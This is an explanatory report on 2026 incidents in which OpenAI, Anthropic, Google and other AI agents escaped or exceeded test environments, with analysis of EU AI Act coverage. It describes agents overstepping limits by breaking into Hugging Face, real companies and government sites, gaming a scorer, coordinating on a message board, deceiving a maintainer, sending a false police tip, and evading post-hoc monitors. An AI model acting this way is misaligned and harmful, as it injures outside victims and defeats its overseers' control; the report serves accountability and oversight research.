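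Of 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. This share may be more informative than the overall one, 700 out of 1,200, because it covers only agents that had the chance to join. The overall share is lower, probably because many agents had finished before 11 July. All these counts are estimates because they depend partly on classifications by GPT-5.6 Sol.

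### Why the agents targeted Hugging Face

At first, OpenAI and Hugging Face both thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". In its timeline, Hugging Face inferred the same goal from what the agents had done.

The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, which suggested a different main motive. Within hours of the main board opening, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. The ExploitGym paper describes such a check, and the agents' instructions warned that they would fail if they used any weakness other than the intended one. The agents therefore looked for a way to deceive the scoring program and searched Hugging Face for clues to how it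 worked.

OpenAI had never built the check into its version of the test, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The attack did not improve their scores.

The investigators examined motives more closely by having GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one motive.

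| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model was limited to one main reason per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records to about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two reasons also overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged that attempt. Many agents had no clear plan and seemed to search in the hope of finding something useful.

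In August, OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver of the attack, but added that many agents had continued it because of what they expected the scorer to check. The evidence suggests that these expectations were the main reason, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Stealing answers was probably a real but secondary aim. Neither explanation involves a wish to harm Hugging Face.

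The agents were trying to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack an elaborate cover-up, which is right only in the narrow sense that the agents were hiding their cheating from the scorer.

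Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part and others held back from particular actions, but these concerns rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. It found that the research model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or tampering with its surroundings, and that both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Agents also joined the message board more often when they had harder tasks and more time to reason. Ninety-three percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training,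 so no outsider has checked this part of the explanation.

### OpenAI's changes and Hugging Face's demands

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. The company has cut internet access for risky tests and now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had improved it with the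 incident in mind before making the estimate.

In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. He argued that an unprecedented attack "deserves an unprecedented response", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* calls the request an invoice, but also explains that it was neither a lawsuit nor a request for cash. Hugging Face has made no public claim for damages.

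OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by the end of July, as TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI over AI* reported. OpenAI later showed the transcripts to the outside investigators but allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Schneier asked in August why US authorities were not charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks later, does not mention a prosecution or a lawsuit.

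## Anthropic's model and the outside organisations it entered

The AI Office wrote to Anthropic because Claude models had entered the computers of outside organisations in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Punto Informatico reports that the office asked each company about the incidents its own agents had caused. Anthropic had no part in the separate attack on Hugging Face, which both OpenAI and the outside investigators attribute to OpenAI's agents.

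Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It disclosed the fourth on 9 September.

### The tests and the open connection

All four incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that creates cybersecurity evaluations for Anthropic and helps run them. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and the usual goal of retrieving a hidden piece of text. Anthropic described the environment in its instructions as a simulation with no internet access.

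The machines were in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed the open connection until late July. Anthropic did not say which company should have closed it, but promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

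The July report covers Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, but the models kept their safety training. OpenAI had switched off filters and also reduced its models' refusals. The Claude models therefore had more of their usual protection than OpenAI's models did, but still attacked real companies.

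### What the models reached at three organisations

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model made no progress against the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it. According to the July report, it took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had found.

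Anthropic later studied the most aggressive of these runs more closely. In its September report, it wrote that the model had downloaded the email addresses of all the service's users, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July report did not mention these actions.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages in isolated environments. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the system. Mythos 5 had not chosen the company as a target and had no information about it when the package was published.

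The usual figure of three organisations includes only this one company from the PyPI incident. It leaves out the owners of the other 14 systems, which also ran hostile code from an Anthropic test but were probably built to do so safely.

In the third incident, the research model was still working when its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for a replacement, scanned about 9,000 potential targets on the internet and broke into the systems of an unrelated company. It downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic first reported in September that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, but a correction the next day reduced this to one.

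Anthropic has not named any of the organisations in its reports or said where they are based, so it is unclear whether any of them was in the EU.

### How Anthropic found the incidents and told the victims

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious records the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs in total. The earliest dated from April.

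On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July. By 9 September it had notified all the affected parties.

The malicious package had attracted attention much earlier. According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, though apparently nobody there knew that it came from an AI test. Outsiders later worked out which package it was. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, credits a person using the name Boyd, who had apparently written about it in early August. Hakan's headline in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard says that a Viennese man stopped the software. That conflicts with Anthropic's account, unless a report from him triggered the automatic removal.

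### The fourth attack

Anthropic's July review missed an incident from January 2026. The company had wanted to publish quickly and had used AI agents to search the records, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for METR, the research organisation that had helped investigate the OpenAI case. Anthropic had asked METR for an independent review.

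Anthropic only then widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. SecurityWeek's headline, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, reverses the order of events. The order matters because preparation for an outside review, not Anthropic's routine checks, brought the January attack to light. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* more accurately reports that the incident went undetected until August despite the earlier review.

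The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its practice target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end the test, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried to stop seven more times. Between these attempts it searched for other ways to finish the task and found an outside party's machine. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model reached its token limit.

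Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, mainly because the model repeatedly tried to stop. Those attempts are a fair reason to be less concerned about the model, but they make the company's testing look worse. Anthropic had traced the incidents in July to a misunderstanding with a partner, but a working stop command might have prevented the January attack even with the internet connection open.

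No official has said whether the AI Office's requests cover the fourth attack. The best hint is a link in Punto Informatico's article on the requests. The article mentions incidents caused by the companies' agents, and the word "caused" links to an earlier story on Claude's fourth attack. The link shows that the journalist had that attack in mind, but it doesn't show what the letter contained. The timing doesn't settle the question, because a letter sent on 24 August would have gone out before the fourth attack, in January, was public, while a later one could have mentioned it. A broadly worded question about agents leaving test environments would cover the attack whenever the letter was sent.

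Anthropic's count of four leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Whether the models took the targets for part of the exercise

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour.

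The July report already described exceptions. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

On 9 September Anthropic largely withdrew its July explanation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, because it had relied on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence and questioned the models at different points. They concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

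The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers took each result the model had received from the computers during its run and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies classified 79 percent of these results as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. The context of the task had apparently changed how the model interpreted the same information.

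Recognising that the internet was real would not necessarily have stopped Mythos 5. The researchers replayed the test from just before the model committed to its plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the systems were on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

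When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 percent of the time. It also said 75 percent of the time that it had permission to enter the company's systems, apparently because the company had the right name and was reachable from the test network. When asked who had given it permission, it always answered that it had none. After the researchers inserted a notice forbidding access into one of the company's responses, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A forceful instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. Clearer instructions from Anthropic would probably have prevented this model's attack.

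The July report presented the research model as the encouraging case because it stopped by itself. But in replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. The replays covered only a short stretch, so the model might have stopped later. In a different experiment, the researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, and it always used this option soon after its target had shut down. This suggests that it attacked outsiders partly because it had no way to quit.

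All these results depend on artificial replays, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers. Its experimental methods for reading a model's internal state gave only weak signs that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about the simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the test, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

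Anthropic identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse, though it did not find a single cause in training. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. Staff suspected these exercises made the model lazy and found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

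### Pauses, monitors and rules for outside testers

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the changes. The most direct change is a real-time monitor that detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated systems. It searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found several badly configured environments that models had made use of, but no harm to outside systems.

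Anthropic also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's commitment to a two-week pause. The lengths of the pauses are a poor guide to which company gave up more, because Anthropic paused only part of its reinforcement learning and has not said how large that part was.

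Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the testers check this before every evaluation.
- The testers confirm beforehand that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed, and forbid internet access instead of merely claiming that there is none.
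- A monitor that knows these limits watches the model continuously, and ends the run if it breaks them.

These rules closely address the known failures. All four incidents involved an open internet connection, and in two of them the model turned to outside organisations after its practice target became unreachable. The rule about wording reflects that Claude was told it had no internet access but was never told to stay off the internet.

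The rules also show how basic the missing precautions were. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April that at one point occupied about 150 product engineers, but it admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run with outside companies. It had generally checked only a sample of test records, and only afterwards.

Monitoring may also be less reliable than the new measures suggest. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from the July report, the new real-time monitors caught them reliably. A second system, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic has added another monitor for this kind of incident while it improves the second system.

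Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulations, but the other protections are still necessary. In a recreation of the faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Criticism and Anthropic's answers

Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives for publishing. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called the July disclosure "quite an unimpressive marketing move" in response to the Hugging Face attack (Scroxton, 2026, *Anthropic perdió el control de Claude*, ComputerWeekly). The July report did compare Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. But Anthropic also disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed and invited questions from regulators, which would be unusual for marketing.

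Members of the US Congress made a more substantial criticism in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the office of Rep. Casar. They objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic had looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. They saw nothing in the company's earlier reply to suggest that its own systems would ever have found the incidents. The lawmakers dated the first incident to April, so they probably wrote the letter before the January attack became public. That attack went unnoticed for about seven months, which supports their argument.

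The lawmakers had also asked for evidence that did not depend on records of what Claude wrote. Anthropic had replied that Mythos 5 recognised publishing the package as a real attack "if its environment were real" but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In their letter, the lawmakers objected that a model able to argue itself out of a correct conclusion was the possibility they wanted Anthropic to rule out. The September report answers this better than the earlier reply, because replaying a run with altered evidence tests what a model does as well as what it writes. Anthropic also largely concedes the point in the report. It defends its first account by saying that it had only a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

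Another complaint concerned outside testing, also a subject of the AI Office's requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, said Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models before release.

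The METR agreement should allow a more independent check of Anthropic's account. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who can share confidential information with it. This remit is broader than that of the outside investigation at OpenAI. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December, so most of what is known about the four incidents still comes from Anthropic.

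### Comparison with the attack on Hugging Face

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached the internet | They exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave a closed test environment | The test environment was connected by mistake |
| Agents involved | About 700 on the estimate of Wijk and colleagues, many of them working together | Seven runs, each working alone |
| Duration | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face | Runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, only partly spent on outside systems |
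| Victims | Hugging Face and four accounts on other services | At least four organisations, and 14 other systems that ran the malicious package |
| Discovery | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents nine days after the break-in | Anthropic found the incidents in old records, up to about seven months later |

The OpenAI attack was larger and more sophisticated than the Claude runs, which mostly used basic techniques. Anthropic's incidents affected at least as many organisations by a narrow count, but none is known to have reached as deeply into a company as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

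In July, Anthropic listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. Two are still accurate: Claude used an open connection and did not have to break out, and Anthropic found the incidents itself, although it started looking only because of OpenAI and missed one of them. The other two mostly no longer hold. Anthropic has stopped describing the incidents as mainly an operational failure, and its replays suggest that the research model stopped partly by luck.

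## Other agent incidents the Commission had in view

The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered more than the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude models. It asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026. Bloomberg published a similar report nine days later. A complete answer from OpenAI would probably have to include its agents' visits to government websites in Australia and the United States.

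Virkkunen's list for the Scientific Panel on 9 October also included Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Punto Informatico, which reported the list, adds that the agents attacked European, Australian and American sites. That sentence may be the journalist's summary and not Virkkunen's, since it links to the outlet's own earlier stories.

### Australian government websites

OpenAI said its models reached several Australian government websites in June "during internal training and evaluation" (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The most serious case involved a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June and said the agent had opened both public and non-public files. The agents did not reach individuals' medical records, according to *OpenAI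 apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

The agents also breached sites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI judged a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". It disclosed another incident, at the New South Wales national parks service, around the start of October.

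These agents do not seem to have been taking a hacking test. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, a study by the company Asymmetric Security, infer from public traces that someone had asked the agents to research public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. If so, the agents turned to intrusion without being told to attack a computer. In that respect the Australian cases are more worrying than the Hugging Face attack, although the agents did much less damage.

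OpenAI found the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It knew of the suspected breaches by mid-August but did not notify Medicare until 10 September, and then only by email to a general government inbox. Albanese made the matter public on 23 September and complained that the notice had come almost three months after the breach. OpenAI had noticed nothing for about two of those months, then waited roughly four more weeks because it wanted to give the government a full account, a decision it now regrets. That four-week wait is well beyond the Code of Practice's 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents, though it is doubtful that this breach would count as one.

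OpenAI apologised on 29 September, Australian time. It promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The article calls the June breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there can access only stored copies of web pages. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

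A week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to an Australian parliamentary committee. He promised to notify any further victims "promptly and directly", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity at the time, so the list of affected sites may not have been final when the AI Office asked for it.

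### Government websites in the United States and Canada

Press reports in late September that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated three US government websites overstated what happened at at least two of them. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, named the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Education Department as targets during testing. Gibson (2026), in *More rogue AI attacks reported*, also wrote that the agents had infiltrated these sites, and added that OpenAI had confirmed the incidents. Smalley and Greig report that the attempt on the Education Department failed and that the SEC data the agents copied was already public. The agents did not have their trainers' permission to copy it.

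*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit lab Transluce, describes agents aggressively probing websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five US states. It reports two crude hacking attempts, one against the Education Department and one against Library and Archives Canada. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in their data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

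The Education Department attempt happened on 17 June, the day before the Medicare breach, during a search for school statistics in which agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026), officials in both countries found no sign of a compromise. The agents were apparently looking for the answer to a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions that Google publishes for testing AI models. This suggests that the agents were being tested, not handling a customer's request, but it does not identify the tester because other companies can use Google's questions too. Transluce says it does "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics resemble activity already linked to the company. OpenAI confirmed an attempt on the Education Department, which may or may not be this one.

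An earlier Transluce report raised the possibility that OpenAI's agents were still active in September and may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the University of New Mexico among the targets. If OpenAI's agents were responsible for the September activity, the restrictions the company announced in August had not fully worked.

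Majid and colleagues are less reassuring than Transluce about what the agents obtained. They found that agents had entered staging environments, copies of a website that its developers use to test changes. They could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data, because some records of the activity had been erased or were inaccessible. Both groups worked from traces visible to outsiders. OpenAI has its own logs and could determine more reliably what the agents obtained.

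### European websites

Punto Informatico does not name the European sites that the agents supposedly attacked, but there are two candidates in the EU in the research on OpenAI's suspected agents. Majid and colleagues found signs that agents had probed the website of the Paris-based International Energy Agency. Cable and colleagues found that agents had used a feature of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, while gathering data from other sites.

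Neither finding shows a break-in at an organisation in the EU. Probing a website can fail, and the agents seem to have used the Portuguese archive as a tool rather than attacked it. The archive is still the more concrete link to the EU, because the agents clearly used its service. The AI Office would also need to establish whose agents they were before it could attribute any effect on the EU to OpenAI, which the company's logs should make possible.

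### Google and Meta

Google was among the last of the large AI laboratories to disclose an incident. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 19 September that the company's Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed the incident to a configuration mistake by Google's testing partner.

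Google's account closely matches what Anthropic disclosed in July, including the number of victims and the role of an outside tester. Google's disclosure came eight weeks after Anthropic started reviewing its own records.

On 26 August, MLex mentioned a hacking incident involving a Meta model, so the incident was known before Google's. Neither this mention nor Virkkunen's establishes what the model reached, what harm it did or whether it was being tested at the time.

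### The UK AI Security Institute and a false police tip

The best-documented incident at an independent evaluator happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 10 of 122 test runs with seven models, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code on GitHub, a site where developers share and review programs. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

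AISI itself discovered the activity through unusual network traffic. Before publishing its report, it told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service and helped remove what they had left behind. AISI also notified other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR.

Whether this counts as a containment breach is debatable. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The blogger onyxdigital notes in *evaluations never sealed* that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The failure was that the model did something on the open internet that the testers had not wanted. Anthropic could therefore plausibly leave the case out of an answer about containment breaches, especially since another organisation ran the test. The AI Office would probably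 still want to hear about it because its general questions also covered outside evaluation.

Anthropic disclosed another incident on 9 October, the day of the panel's special meeting. During a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through the force's online form. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The false tip could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, although the model did not hack anything.

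### Incidents in ordinary use

All of these incidents, except possibly Meta's, seem to have happened during tests or training. AISI saw no clear indication that the models it examined had behaved similarly outside testing, though it had tested them in configurations that are not on sale. The nearest example from ordinary use is an attack on South Korean banks, where a hacker used Claude agents and an AI hacking tool. That was deliberate misuse by a person, so it is not a loss of control in the same sense.

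The lack of known cases in ordinary use is only weak evidence that they do not happen. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised contact between Claude and Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used Claude on those systems, citing the company's "zero data retention" policy. A company can search its test records much more thoroughly than conversations it has not kept. This gap makes the AI Office's general question about monitoring more relevant.

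### The Scientific Panel's special meeting

The panel's meeting on 9 October covered loss-of-control incidents, among other subjects. Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The panel already had some direct knowledge of the best-known case, the Hugging Face attack, because panel member Hjalmar Wijk was one of the three outside investigators. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members' choice for chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

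The meeting's only publicly known result is that the panel contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission said in its November statement that this contribution came after the meeting. Punto Informatico's report that the requests followed the panel's advice was therefore at least partly right, although it cannot apply to the August letters. The statement is also strong evidence that the AI Office asked about the incidents in a second round, at least partly after 9 October.

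The Commission's phrase "contributed questions" describes a modest role and does not imply that the panel used its formal right to ask for an information request. In its statement, the Commission did not identify which questions came from the panel or mention any other advice from the special meeting.

The panel met again on 23 November, when the AI Office briefed it on the first enforcement actions. Members discussed the scope of their future work on loss of control, cyber risk and evaluations, among other subjects.

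### Why the Commission named only OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has publicly named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about loss-of-control incidents. Google and Meta may have received the general questions in August, but the Commission has not announced any request to either company about its agents, and it has not explained the difference.

The seriousness of the incidents does not fully explain it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, but Google's incident looks much like Anthropic's.

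Timing is a better but incomplete explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in talks with the Commission about their incidents since July. Google disclosed its incident only in September, so its talks may have been at an earlier stage. Timing would not explain the treatment of Meta, whose incident was public by August. Google and Meta may also have satisfied the AI Office informally, or received letters that the Commission has not mentioned.

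## Whether the AI Act covers a test that escapes

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews reported the dispute in October, along with a Commission official's response that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

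Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argued against the Commission, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In his view, lawmakers never anticipated agents escaping from tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious, saying that experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model before it is released, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

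### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(8), as reproduced by the German law firm activeMind.legal, exempts from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or starts using it itself in the EU, for the system's intended purpose.

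A company does both deliberately. Nobody supplied a customer with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack was not their intended purpose. The text therefore supports Scannell's view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has entered service.

Gori describes the Act as a whole as product legislation built around these two concepts. He compares it with EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer defend itself by arguing that it never meant the product to leave its control. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want the outcome, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. The comparison helps the companies argue that they did not put an agent into service, but not that they took enough care.

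Article 2(6) is narrower. It excludes models that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the copy published by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. GPT-5.6 Sol cannot qualify, because OpenAI sells it. OpenAI's research model is more likely to qualify, since the company says it never intended to release it. But OpenAI had trained that model to persist with hard tasks and work with other agents, skills that are useful in a product. If OpenAI used the results to improve its commercial models, research was probably not the model's sole purpose.

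The exclusion also covers an exempt model's output. A company's lawyers could argue that output includes the commands its agents sent to someone else's servers, though legislators more likely meant research results.

Other laws still apply to a test covered by either exclusion. Article 2(8) requires companies to follow other applicable EU law during testing. Recital 25, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that research should meet recognised ethical and professional standards. Data-protection rules and national laws against computer intrusion apply whether or not a model is on sale. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal non-profit in California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

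### The exception for real-world testing

Article 2(8) ends, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The agents attacked real companies, which seems to support the Commission, but the sentence may not apply because Article 3 defines such testing narrowly, as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI did not plan such a test. The definition also refers to AI systems, not models, so it is unclear how it applies to the evaluation of a model.

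Anthropic's incidents fit the exception better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's test machines had an open internet connection from the start, while OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment. In the ordinary sense of the words, Anthropic was testing in real-world conditions without knowing it. A regulator could argue that the exception depends on the actual conditions, whatever the company believed. The requirement that the system be tested for its intended purpose would still be an obstacle.

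*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, treats purely technical checks, unrelated to a system's clinical purpose, as potentially part of the development phase. A cybersecurity evaluation resembles a technical check more than a trial of a finished product. But the article also lists simulated environments supplemented with live data among the ways a company might try to get around the Act, which is a reason not to rely entirely on a company's own description of its test.

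### Risks that stem from development

Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a stronger argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would seem to add little if the duty applied only after a model goes on sale.

Two other parts of the Act support this reading. The duty to notify the Commission of a model above the computing threshold can arise before release, and Recital 114 also calls for evaluations before release.

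The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow this reading. In a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, months before any release. In September 2026 the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model".

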